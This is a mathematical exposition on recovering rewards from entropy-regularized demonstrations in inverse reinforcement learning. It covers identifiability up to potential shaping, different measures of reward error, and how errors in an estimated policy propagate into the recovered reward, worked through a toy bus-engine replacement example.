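# Stability and sample complexity of reward recovery from entropy-regularized demonstrations

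## What demonstrations reveal about a reward, and what can go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a decision-maker wants from a record of its decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, an analyst has a log of decisions (the demonstrations) made by a person or machine (the demonstrator) and looks for a reward that would explain them. Typical cases in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) include economists watching workers choose between job offers, health researchers studying physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers with recordings of expert pilots. The log contains the choices and usually what happened next, but never the reward.

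In a well-known example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses in Madison, Wisconsin, to try to work out how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance, weighed the price of replacing an engine against the cost of running an old one. Part of that running cost is the goodwill a company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no direct data on this loss, so he had to infer it from Zurcher's decisions.

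Zurcher's replacement frequencies are enough to reproduce his decisions under present conditions, but they are a poor guide to what he will do if the city buys engines that last twice as long. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting behavior in a changed environment requires the reward the agent really faces, and a reward that merely fits the old behavior may not be enough.

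### Decisions over time

The standard model of such decisions is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a unit of reward ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

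A toy version of Zurcher's job needs two states and two actions. Each month an engine is fresh or worn, and the superintendent keeps it or replaces it. A fresh engine that he keeps is worn by next month with probability 0.5. A worn engine that he keeps stays worn. After a replacement the engine is fresh next month. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that he replaces one fresh engine in ten and half of the worn ones. (All these numbers are made up.)

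If the superintendent simply maximized expected discounted reward, he would typically settle on one action per state, and his log would reveal very little about the reward. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. Real logs are also less regular. Among the 124 replacements in Rust's full sample, the mileage at replacement ranged from 83,400 to 387,400, which is hard to explain by a fixed rule based on mileage alone.

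### The entropy bonus and the softmax rule

Entropy regularization deals with both troubles by changing what the demonstrator maximizes. Each step now pays the reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ when two actions each have probability $1/2$. The weight $\lambda > 0$ is the temperature. The entropy bonus models choices that are good on average but individually noisy. The model does not require people to value randomness for its own sake, and they probably don't.

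Two quantities describe the solution. The soft value $V(s)$ is the most that the demonstrator can expect to collect from state $s$ onward, bonus included. The soft Q, written $Q(s,a)$, is the same thing when the first action is fixed at $a$, leaving out the bonus for that first choice:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma (PV)(s,a),\qquad (PV)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

In state $s$ the demonstrator then picks probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ to maximize $\sum_a \pi(a|s)Q(s,a)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s))$. At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one action to another can help, and this forces $Q(s,a)-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ to take the same value for every action. Averaging that common value over the actions gives back the quantity being maximized, so the common value is $V(s)$. Hence

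$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The left-hand formula is the softmax rule, and a policy of this form is soft-optimal. The right-hand formula follows because the probabilities must sum to one. Substituting the definition of $Q$ into it gives the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow. This equation has exactly one solution. Kang's proof uses the fact that if two guesses at $Q$ differ by at most $x$ anywhere, applying the equation once brings them within $\gamma x$ of each other, so repeated applications shrink the difference between any two guesses toward zero.

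The temperature $\lambda$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in $Q$. Suppose the soft Q-value of keeping a fresh engine is 2.2 higher than that of replacing it. The superintendent then keeps it 90% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, about 99% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 75% at $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the rule approaches plain maximization.

Economists derive the same rule from dynamic discrete choice models. The agent maximizes ordinary reward, but every month each option also carries a random taste shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the analyst sees softmax choices. Rust's bus study uses such a model. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that an analyst can invert choice probabilities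 to get differences in the values of actions. With Gumbel shocks, the inversion is $Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\lambda\log\big(\pi(a|s)/\pi(b|s)\big)$. Kang proves that when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and $\lambda = 1$, the entropy-regularized and discrete choice models share the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of observable data. In that case, data on states and actions cannot distinguish an agent who likes randomness from one with hidden tastes.

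### Which rewards fit

The softmax rule makes the policy a function of the reward. Running the function backwards takes two equations. Taking logarithms in the softmax rule gives $Q = V+\lambda\log\pi$, and the definition of soft Q gives $Q=r+\gamma PV$. Setting them equal and solving for the reward,

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma(PV)(s,a).$$

A long enough log supplies $\pi$ and $P$. It does not supply $V$, because $V$ depends on the reward, which is the thing missing. And it turns out that any function will do in its place. Pick any $f(s)$ at all, and define

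$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma(Pf)(s,a).$$

Substituting $V=f$ into the soft Bellman equation gives a soft Q of $f+\lambda\log\pi$. Its log-sum-exp is $f+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)$, which equals $f$ because the probabilities sum to one. So $f$ is the only solution of the equation, and the softmax rule returns the original policy. Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that, for a fixed policy that gives every action positive probability, each choice of $f$ corresponds to exactly one reward, which has $f$ as its soft value. Kang traces the same finding in econometrics to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

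This family is the reward class of the policy. Its members differ by terms of the form $f(s)-\gamma(Pf)(s,a)$, known as potential shaping. At each step, shaping adds $f$ of the current state and subtracts the expected discounted $f$ of the next state. In the expected discounted sum over time, these terms cancel except for $f$ of the starting state. The demonstrator's actions can't affect that value, so shaping doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior.

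With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ values remain undetermined, one for each state. The superintendent in the toy example has four rewards, two observable probabilities and two free values. At $\lambda = 1$, setting $f$ to zero for a fresh engine and to 0, −2 or 2 for a worn one gives three different rewards that produce his policy.

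| Engine and action | Probability | $f$(worn) = 0 | $f$(worn) = −2 | $f$(worn) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, keep | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.795 | −1.005 |
| Fresh, replace | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| Worn, keep | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.893 | −0.493 |
| Worn, replace | 0.5 | −0.693 | −2.693 | 1.307 |

With $f = -2$, the superintendent finds replacing a worn engine expensive but accepts the expense because a fresh engine benefits him later. With $f = 2$, he receives a reward of 1.307 from the replacement itself and sees no particular benefit in having a fresh engine afterwards. He replaces the same engines with the same frequencies in both cases, so a longer log would not distinguish the two rewards.

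The column with $f = 0$ gives the log-policy reward, $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. Its soft value is zero in every state because the average reward and the entropy bonus cancel. These are −0.693 and +0.693 for a worn engine, and −0.325 and +0.325 for a fresh one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this reward as a stand-in for the true one, since the difference in value between two policies under the same dynamics and discount is the same for every reward in the class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that fitting a policy to the logged data by maximum likelihood is equivalent to fitting a reward of the form $\lambda\log\pi$ with a standard inverse method, so copying the demonstrator already recovers one particular reward.

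If a policy gives every action positive probability, its log-policy reward is well defined and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Reward recovery therefore always has a solution for such policies. But a model with an unrestricted reward can fit any of them perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator was maximizing anything.

### Estimated inputs and assumed inputs

The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies when the analyst knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the temperature and the discount factor exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates the policy and transition probabilities and assumes values for the temperature and discount factor.

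The policy and the transition probabilities have to be estimated from data. The simplest estimates are observed frequencies, namely the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator chose each action, and the share of times an action in a state led to each next state. Cao and colleagues note that both converge to the truth if the demonstrator visits every state and tries every action infinitely often. This does not bound the error from a finite log. Suppose the toy log contains 20 months with a fresh engine. The chance that it shows no replacement of a fresh engine is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. In that case the estimated probability of replacement is zero, and the recovered log-policy reward, which is its logarithm, is minus infinity. The true value is −2.303.

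An error in the transition probabilities affects the recovered reward through the term $\gamma Pf$. If the analyst estimates the monthly chance of wear as 0.6 when it is 0.5, the reward for keeping a fresh engine in the $f=-2$ column rises from 0.795 to 0.975. The log-policy reward does not change, because $f$ is zero there.

The temperature $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ have to be assumed. For any $\lambda$ above zero and any $\gamma$ in the allowed range, the log-policy reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. A log from a single environment, however long, therefore provides no evidence for one pair of values over another unless the analyst restricts the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues accordingly treat the discount as known and fix $\lambda = 1$, since doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Statistical analysis of Inverse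 Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) also takes both values as given, but it estimates the policy and, for its practical method, does not assume that the transition law is known.

Restricting the reward to a few parameters gives only limited help in estimating the discount factor. Rust restricted his cost function this way, which let him test a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 against zero, meaning that Zurcher gave no thought to next month. He concluded that the data clearly rejected zero, but Ferrall (2021) points out in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* that the test's p-value was 0.053. Ten years of records could barely distinguish planning decades ahead from not planning at all, so it seems fair to call the discount factor an assumption even when someone has tried to estimate it.

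Small errors in the inputs can lead to a large error in the reward, even though for a fixed $f$ the formula for the class is linear in $P$ and smooth in $\pi$ as long as no probability gets near zero. A reward can fit the demonstrations almost perfectly and still be badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case with two states, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0, and demonstrators in two environments. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the demonstrator's choices give no information about which state is better. In the second, they have a very slight effect. Exact knowledge of both policies would let the analyst recover the reward up to a constant, but with approximate knowledge, the exact opposite of the true reward, −1 for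 the good state, also fits both demonstrators almost perfectly. An agent that optimizes this reward in a third environment falls short of the best achievable total by about 4.81.

Another question is how many demonstrations are enough to bring the error below a given level. Answering it requires a convergence rate, since knowing that the observed action frequencies eventually converge is not enough. The rate may depend on how rare the rarest action is, the number of states, and what the analyst already knows about the form of the reward.

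The toy case shows that which input demands the most data for a given accuracy in the reward depends on which member of the class one wants to recover. For the log-policy reward, the transition probabilities require no data, and all the difficulty comes from rarely chosen actions. For the other two columns of the table, both inputs matter. The answer also depends on how one measures the distance between two rewards. If they differ only by shaping, the difference has no effect on behavior under the dynamics that produced the log, and one could reasonably not count it as an error.

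## Choosing the target and the measure of error

Suppose two analysts study the same long log of the superintendent's decisions. One reports the $f=-2$ column of the table above as his reward, and the other reports the $f=2$ column. Both columns fit his policy exactly, but they differ by 4 in the reward for replacing a worn engine. Whether either analyst has made an error depends on what they were supposed to recover (the target) and how we measure error (the distance). Researchers make these choices differently, so two bounds with the same $\varepsilon$ may not be comparable.

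### The whole set of compatible rewards

The most cautious target is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the demonstrator's policy. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this target because it postpones the choice of a single reward. They compare the true set $\mathcal R$ with the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ by the Hausdorff distance. Given a distance $d$ between individual rewards, this is

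$$\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

The error is the larger of two worst-case distances, one from a true reward to the nearest estimated reward and the other from an estimated reward to the nearest true reward. Both are needed because an estimated set containing only one correct reward would have zero distance in the second direction but a large distance in the first, since it misses most of the true set.

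Metelli and colleagues take $d$ to be the largest absolute difference over states, actions and time steps. Their demonstrator always picks a best action instead of following a soft-optimal policy, so only which actions he takes matters, not how often he takes them. The number of steps is finite, and the reward lies between −1 and 1. If the reward is not restricted further, they prove that similar problems have similar feasible sets. This can fail if the reward may depend only on the state. In their example, a shift of size $\varepsilon$ in the transition probabilities reverses which of two outcomes the demonstrator's action makes more likely, and the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart however small $\varepsilon$ is.

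For a soft-optimal demonstrator and unrestricted rewards, the feasible set is the reward class, an affine subspace that is unbounded in the shaping directions. When the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the true and estimated subspaces are parallel and the Hausdorff distance is the gap between them. When the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, the subspaces are generally not parallel, which makes the distance infinite. Another drawback is that even an accurate set does not give the user a single reward to work with. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee on the set relates to a guarantee on one reward that some rule selects from it.

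### The distance between two classes

The gap between the parallel sheets is the class distance. To compute it, subtract one reward from the other and then remove as much of the difference as shaping can remove:

$$\|[r-\hat r]\|=\min_f\ \|\,r-\hat r+f-\gamma Pf\,\|.$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this quotient norm in their 2024 paper on transfer, with the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) on the right-hand side of the definition. The two analysts' columns are 4.40 apart in the Euclidean norm, but the distance between their classes is zero.

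The class distance controls comparisons between policies. A policy's expected total reward is a sum over state-action pairs of the reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy visits the pair. Shaping terms are perpendicular to every difference between two such sets of frequencies, so only the part of the error that shaping cannot remove affects which policy looks better, or by how much. At $\gamma=0.9$, a class distance of 0.1 means that the estimated difference in total reward between any two policies is off by at most about 1.41. (The frequencies of two policies differ by at most $\sqrt2$ in the Euclidean norm, and the discounted time steps add up to 10.)

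This holds only for the transition probabilities $P$ in the formula. If the engines lasted longer, the two analysts would predict different behavior. If the reward has to work under arbitrary dynamics, two rewards are equivalent only when they differ by the same constant everywhere, so the distance should take the minimum over constants instead of over $f$. The two columns are then 4.21 apart.

### One normalized reward

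People who want to read a reward usually want one reward and not a class. A normalization is a rule that picks it. van der Laan and colleagues cover most of the usual rules with one condition. Fix a reference policy $\nu$ and a known function $g$, and require that

$$\sum_a\nu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

If $g=0$ and $\nu$ always takes the same action, that action has reward zero in every state. If $g=0$ and $\nu$ picks all actions equally often, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one bounded reward in the class meets the condition, and they give a formula for it. When $g=0$, one treats $\lambda\log\pi$ as the reward, computes the expected total $q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ and then following $\nu$ (without entropy bonuses), and subtracts the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under $\nu$. The normalized reward is therefore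 the advantage of taking action $a$ once and then following $\nu$, compared with following $\nu$ from the start. It is the same for every member of the class.

In the toy example, the reference action is "keep". Keeping a worn engine forever yields −0.693 a month, for a discounted total of −6.931. Replacing it once and then always keeping yields −5.970. The difference, 0.962, is the normalized reward for replacing a worn engine.

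The least-squares reward of Belomestny and colleagues is the member of the class with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. It is unique because, in the norm given by these weights, $f-\gamma Pf$ is at least $1-\gamma$ times as large as $f$, so any nonzero $f$ changes the reward. Out of every 19 months, on average, the superintendent keeps a fresh engine in 9, replaces a fresh one in 1, keeps a worn one in 4.5 and replaces a worn one in 4.5. The different rules give the following rewards.

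| Engine and action | Keep = 0 | Replace = 0 | Sum to zero | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, keep | 0 | 2.921 | 1.247 | 0.193 |
| Fresh, replace | −1.716 | 0 | −1.247 | −1.822 |
| Worn, keep | 0 | 1.448 | 0.297 | −0.172 |
| Worn, replace | 0.962 | 0 | −0.297 | 0.191 |

All four columns produce the same policy, but in two of them replacing a worn engine has a higher reward this month than keeping it, and in the other two it has a lower one. So even a very accurate estimate of a normalized reward explains a person's preferences only if there is a reason to believe the normalization. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option whose reward is plausibly zero. Without such a reason, the normalization is only a convention.

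Once the rule is fixed, the error can be an ordinary norm of the difference, such as the largest error over all state-action pairs. Belomestny and colleagues use the mean square weighted by the demonstrator's own frequencies. When the transition probabilities are known, this equals the squared class distance in the same weighted norm, because the least-squares rule already removes everything that shaping can. This measure gives little weight to rare actions. If the only error is an error of 1 in the reward for replacing a fresh engine, the root-mean-square error is only 0.23. The weights also come from one demonstrator in one environment, so the same true reward will generally have a different least-squares version elsewhere.

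### Error in the parameters

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, the natural target is the weight vector $\theta$. The Euclidean error $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|$ is easy to understand, but it depends on units. If an analyst records mileage in thousands of miles instead of miles, the mileage coefficient and its error both become a thousand times larger. The Euclidean norm also fully counts errors in the weights on feature combinations that have almost no effect on behavior, and no reasonable number of demonstrations could determine those weights accurately.

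Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in their 2026 paper on fast rates, instead use

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_H^2=(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

where the information matrix $H$ (no relation to the entropy $H(\pi)$) contains the second derivatives of the soft-optimal value in $\theta$. Directions that leave the behavior unchanged get weight zero, and a change of units makes no difference. In a problem with one state, two actions and the reward gap between them as the only parameter, $H=p(1-p)/\lambda$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action. At $\lambda=1$ this is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$, since near-certain choices say little about how large the gap is.

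Given enough demonstrations, the $H$-weighted squared error is within constant factors of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the fitted policy and the best policy in the model. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to a trajectory, so the weighted error suits imitation. It is a poor guide if the reward will be used in another setting, where directions that it gives little weight may matter a great deal.

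### Rewards rescaled to unit size

Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change which of two policies earns more in expectation (leaving out the entropy bonus), but it moves the reward a long way in any norm. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that remove this effect. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". The version in Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces each reward $r$ by $c(r)$, the equivalent reward with the smallest Euclidean norm, and then divides by that norm:

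$$d(r_1,r_2)=\tfrac12\left\|\frac{c(r_1)}{\|c(r_1)\|}-\frac{c(r_2)}{\|c(r_2)\|}\right\|.$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A reward that makes all policies equally good has $c(r)=0$, which stays at zero, and is 0.5 from every other reward. (Skalse and Abate also put unrelated, orthogonal rewards at about 0.5, but by their formula the distance is $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71.)

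The case for STARC distances is that they bound regret from above and below. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under $r_2$. The loss under $r_1$, as a share of the difference between the best and worst totals possible under $r_1$, is at most a constant times $d(r_1,r_2)$. Some such switch also loses at least another constant times $d(r_1,r_2)$. Skalse and colleagues also tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier rescaled distance that does not use the transition probabilities. Their STARC distance removes shaping by taking advantages over a uniformly random policy, which amounts to the sum-to-zero normalization in the table above.

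Rescaling the reward changes how a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves, but STARC distance does not measure this change. At $\lambda=1$, a reward with a gap of 0.01 between two actions and one with a gap of 5 are at STARC distance zero, yet the demonstrator picks the better action 50.25% of the time under the first and 99.3% under the second.

### Two nearly equal policies with opposite rewards

Rescaling can also make recovery unstable. Suppose there are one state and two actions, $\lambda=1$, and the first action's reward exceeds the second's by $g$. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the softmax rule gives the first action probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. This is 0.5025 for $g=0.01$ and 0.4975 for $g=-0.01$.

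With shaping removed, the two rewards are $(0.005,-0.005)$ and $(-0.005,0.005)$. Their class distance is 0.014, so mistaking one for the other is a tiny error by that measure. After rescaling, they become $(0.707,-0.707)$ and $(-0.707,0.707)$, and their STARC distance is 1, the largest possible value.

The number of choices an analyst must observe to tell them apart follows from the standard error of a frequency near one half, which is $0.5/\sqrt n$ after $n$ choices. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, and it has to be narrower than the 0.0025 that separates 0.5025 from 0.5:

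$$1.96\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}=0.0025\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=392^2\approx 154{,}000.$$

Even then, the interval excludes 0.5 in only about half of all logs of that length. Determining the sign in four logs out of five takes about 314,000 choices. For a gap of 1, about 35 choices are enough. The required number grows roughly as $1/g^2$ as the gap $g$ shrinks.

About 1,540 choices are enough to estimate $g$ to within 0.1, even if $g$ is almost zero. The same log can therefore give a good estimate of the reward but no information about the estimate's STARC distance from the true reward.

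Skalse and Abate use pairs of this kind, $\varepsilon r$ and $-\varepsilon r$, to explain why small errors in a policy can produce large STARC errors. They show that requiring rewards to have a minimum Euclidean norm doesn't help. In the one-state problem, the rewards $(5.01,\,5.00)$ and $(5.00,\,5.01)$ both have norm 7.08, but nearly all of it comes from a constant that shaping removes, and the gaps are still 0.01 and −0.01. Stability requires a minimum on the size of $c(r)$ instead, which means the demonstrator must care enough about something that his actions affect. This minimum helps because the STARC distance is never more than the class distance divided by $\|c(r_1)\|+\|c(r_2)\|$. In the example this ratio is $0.014/0.014=1$.

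### Regret of the retrained policy

If the recovered reward will be used to train an agent, one can measure error by how much return the agent loses instead of by a distance between rewards. Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for the recovered reward $\hat r$. The loss, called regret, is $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)-J(r,\hat\pi)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include the entropy bonus in $J$, while Skalse and colleagues leave it out.

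In the example with the wrong sign, an agent that keeps the entropy bonus loses 0.00005 per step. An agent without it always takes the worse action and loses 0.01 per step. Both losses are small, but 0.01 is the whole difference between the best and the worst policy, so the STARC distance is 1. The wrong sign is acceptable here if only the absolute loss matters, but not if the reward will be used where mistakes can cause larger losses, as in the case with a regret of 4.81.

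For rewards that will be reused under other transition laws, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of transition laws if the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under every law in the set. Low regret is a weaker requirement than an accurate reward. In the finite-horizon setting of Metelli and colleagues, a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the largest reward error implies a bound on regret proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps.

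A badly wrong reward can still lead to a good policy, so low regret does not show that the recovered reward is accurate. Skalse and colleagues add that measuring regret by experiment means training a policy, which takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. Regret also depends on the true reward, so it can be computed directly only in simulations and proofs.

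The right pairing of target and measure depends on what the reward is for.

| Purpose | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrator in the same environment | The policy, or any reward in its class | Divergence between trajectories; for linear rewards, parameter error weighted by $H$ |
| Explain what the demonstrator values | A normalized reward, if the normalization is credible; otherwise the whole feasible set | Largest or mean-square error; for the set, Hausdorff distance |
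| Compare policies under the same dynamics | The reward class | Class distance; STARC if only the ranking matters |
| Reuse the reward under other dynamics | The reward up to a constant | Regret under the new dynamics |

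## How an error in the policy becomes an error in the reward

Suppose an analyst knows the transition probabilities, the temperature and the discount factor exactly, and the only error is in the policy, such as putting the probability of an action at 0.22 when it is really 0.20. If the map from policies to rewards is Lipschitz, a policy error of size $x$ changes the recovered reward by at most a constant times $x$, and the size of that constant determines how tight the bound is. The smoothness of the softmax rule does not guarantee such a bound. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that robustness to small errors in the observed policy is a continuity condition on the inverse of the map from rewards to policies.

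The inverse map is Lipschitz in class distance as long as no action is too rare, and its Lipschitz constant does not depend on the discount factor. Normalizing the reward can multiply the error by up to $2/(1-\gamma)$.

### The bound in class distance

Let $\pi$ be the true policy and $\hat\pi$ the estimate. Both reward classes use the same $P$, so any reward in one differs from any reward in the other by $\lambda(\log\hat\pi-\log\pi)$ plus a shaping term. The class distance is what remains under the best choice of that term:

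$$\|[r-\hat r]\|=\min_f\big\|\lambda(\log\hat\pi-\log\pi)+f-\gamma Pf\big\|\ \le\ \lambda\,\|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi\|.$$

The inequality holds in any norm, because $f=0$ is one of the candidates and a better $f$ can only shrink the result.

To get a bound in terms of the probabilities themselves, let $\pi_{\min}$ be a number that no action probability in either policy falls below. The slope of the logarithm at $p$ is $1/p$, so between two such probabilities the logarithm changes by at most $1/\pi_{\min}$ times their difference. Hence

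$$\|[r-\hat r]\|\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{\pi_{\min}}\,\|\hat\pi-\pi\|.$$

In the toy problem, suppose the analyst estimates that the superintendent replaces 8% of fresh engines when he really replaces 10%. At $\lambda=1$ the log-probability of replacing is off by 0.223 and that of keeping by 0.022, so the class distance is at most 0.224 in the Euclidean norm. The second bound, with $\pi_{\min}=0.08$, gives 0.354. It is looser because it uses the rare action's probability for both actions.

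Neither bound contains $\gamma$, because getting from a policy to some reward in its class only requires taking a logarithm in each state separately, without summing over future steps. The bounds are therefore the same for a superintendent who looks ten months ahead and one who looks centuries ahead.

### Very rare actions

The constant $\lambda/\pi_{\min}$ has no upper limit, and a better proof could not give a bounded one. For example, with one state, two actions and $\lambda=1$, one demonstrator might pick the second action with probability $10^{-6}$ and another with probability $10^{-9}$. The first demonstrator's reward for the common action exceeds that for the rare one by 13.8, and the second demonstrator's by 20.7. These gaps differ by $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ (or $6.9\lambda$ at other temperatures), so the class distance between the two rewards is 4.9 in the Euclidean norm. Replacing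 $10^{-9}$ with a smaller positive probability can make this distance arbitrarily large, while the two policies' probabilities for each action still differ by less than $10^{-6}$.

Anyone who only wants to imitate these demonstrators can ignore the difference between them, but it matters when circumstances change. If the rare action came with an extra reward of 17, the first demonstrator would take it 96% of the time and the second 2.4% of the time. Without the extra reward, a log of 100,000 choices from either demonstrator would probably not contain the rare action.

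The STARC distance between these two rewards is zero. STARC distance is unstable when demonstrators are nearly indifferent, while class distance is unstable when they are nearly certain.

A common remedy is clipping, which raises every estimated probability below some floor to the floor. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif et al., 2020) recommends it for its method, which estimates the policy, then soft Q, then the reward, because the logarithm becomes very large and negative when an estimated probability is too small. In the toy log with 20 fresh-engine months and no replacement, a floor of 0.01 changes the recovered reward for replacing from minus infinity to −4.6, against a true −2.3. Clipping does not help when an action's true probability is below the floor. With a floor of 0.001 and a true probability of $10^{-6}$, the recovered reward stays 6.9 too high (at $\lambda=1$) however long the log is,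 because the floor determines it.

### Temperature and the action gap

How small can $\pi_{\min}$ be? Let the action gap $\Gamma$ be the largest difference in soft Q between two actions in the same state. By the softmax rule, the probability of action $a$ is one divided by the sum of $\exp((Q(s,b)-Q(s,a))/\lambda)$ over all actions $b$. The term for $a$ itself is 1, and each of the other $A-1$ terms is at most $\exp(\Gamma/\lambda)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Belomestny and colleagues use the resulting bound,

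$$\pi_{\min}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+(A-1)\,e^{\Gamma/\lambda}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\pi_{\min}}\ \le\ \lambda\big(1+(A-1)\,e^{\Gamma/\lambda}\big).$$

In the toy problem, $\Gamma=\log 9\approx 2.2$, which comes from the fresh engine. The bound is then 0.1, which equals the smallest probability in the policy.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero with $\Gamma$ fixed, the constant grows exponentially in $1/\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is large, the exponential is close to 1 and the constant grows like $A\lambda$. The constant is therefore smallest at an intermediate temperature. For two actions, its derivative is zero when $e^x(x-1)=1$, where $x=\Gamma/\lambda$, which gives $x\approx1.28$. The minimum is near $\lambda=0.78\,\Gamma$, where the constant is about $3.6\,\Gamma$.

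| $\lambda/\Gamma$ | Smallest probability the gap allows | $\lambda/\pi_{\min}$, in units of $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 2,203 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 29.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 21.1 |

Small policy errors cause large errors in the estimated gap at both ends of the table, but for different reasons. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the estimated policy is off by about one percentage point. At $\lambda=10$, the demonstrator takes the better action 52.5% of the time. An estimate of 53.5% would give a gap of 1.40, because at this temperature a large difference in reward barely changes the choices. At $\lambda=0.1$, the demonstrator takes the better action 99.995% of the time, and an estimate of 99% would give a gap of 0.46. At $\lambda=0.78$, a one-point error changes the estimated gap by only about 0.05.

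The analyst usually doesn't know $\Gamma$ in advance. If the analyst knows only that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, then $\Gamma$ can be as large as $2R/(1-\gamma)$. No policy collects more than $R+\lambda\log A$ per step, and choosing uniformly at random collects at least $-R+\lambda\log A$, so soft values in two states differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting this difference and adding the difference in first-step rewards gives at most $2R+2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)=2R/(1-\gamma)$. The guaranteed $\pi_{\min}$ therefore depends exponentially on the horizon, which was absent from the bound in class distance. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and two actions, the guaranteed $\pi_{\min}$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$.

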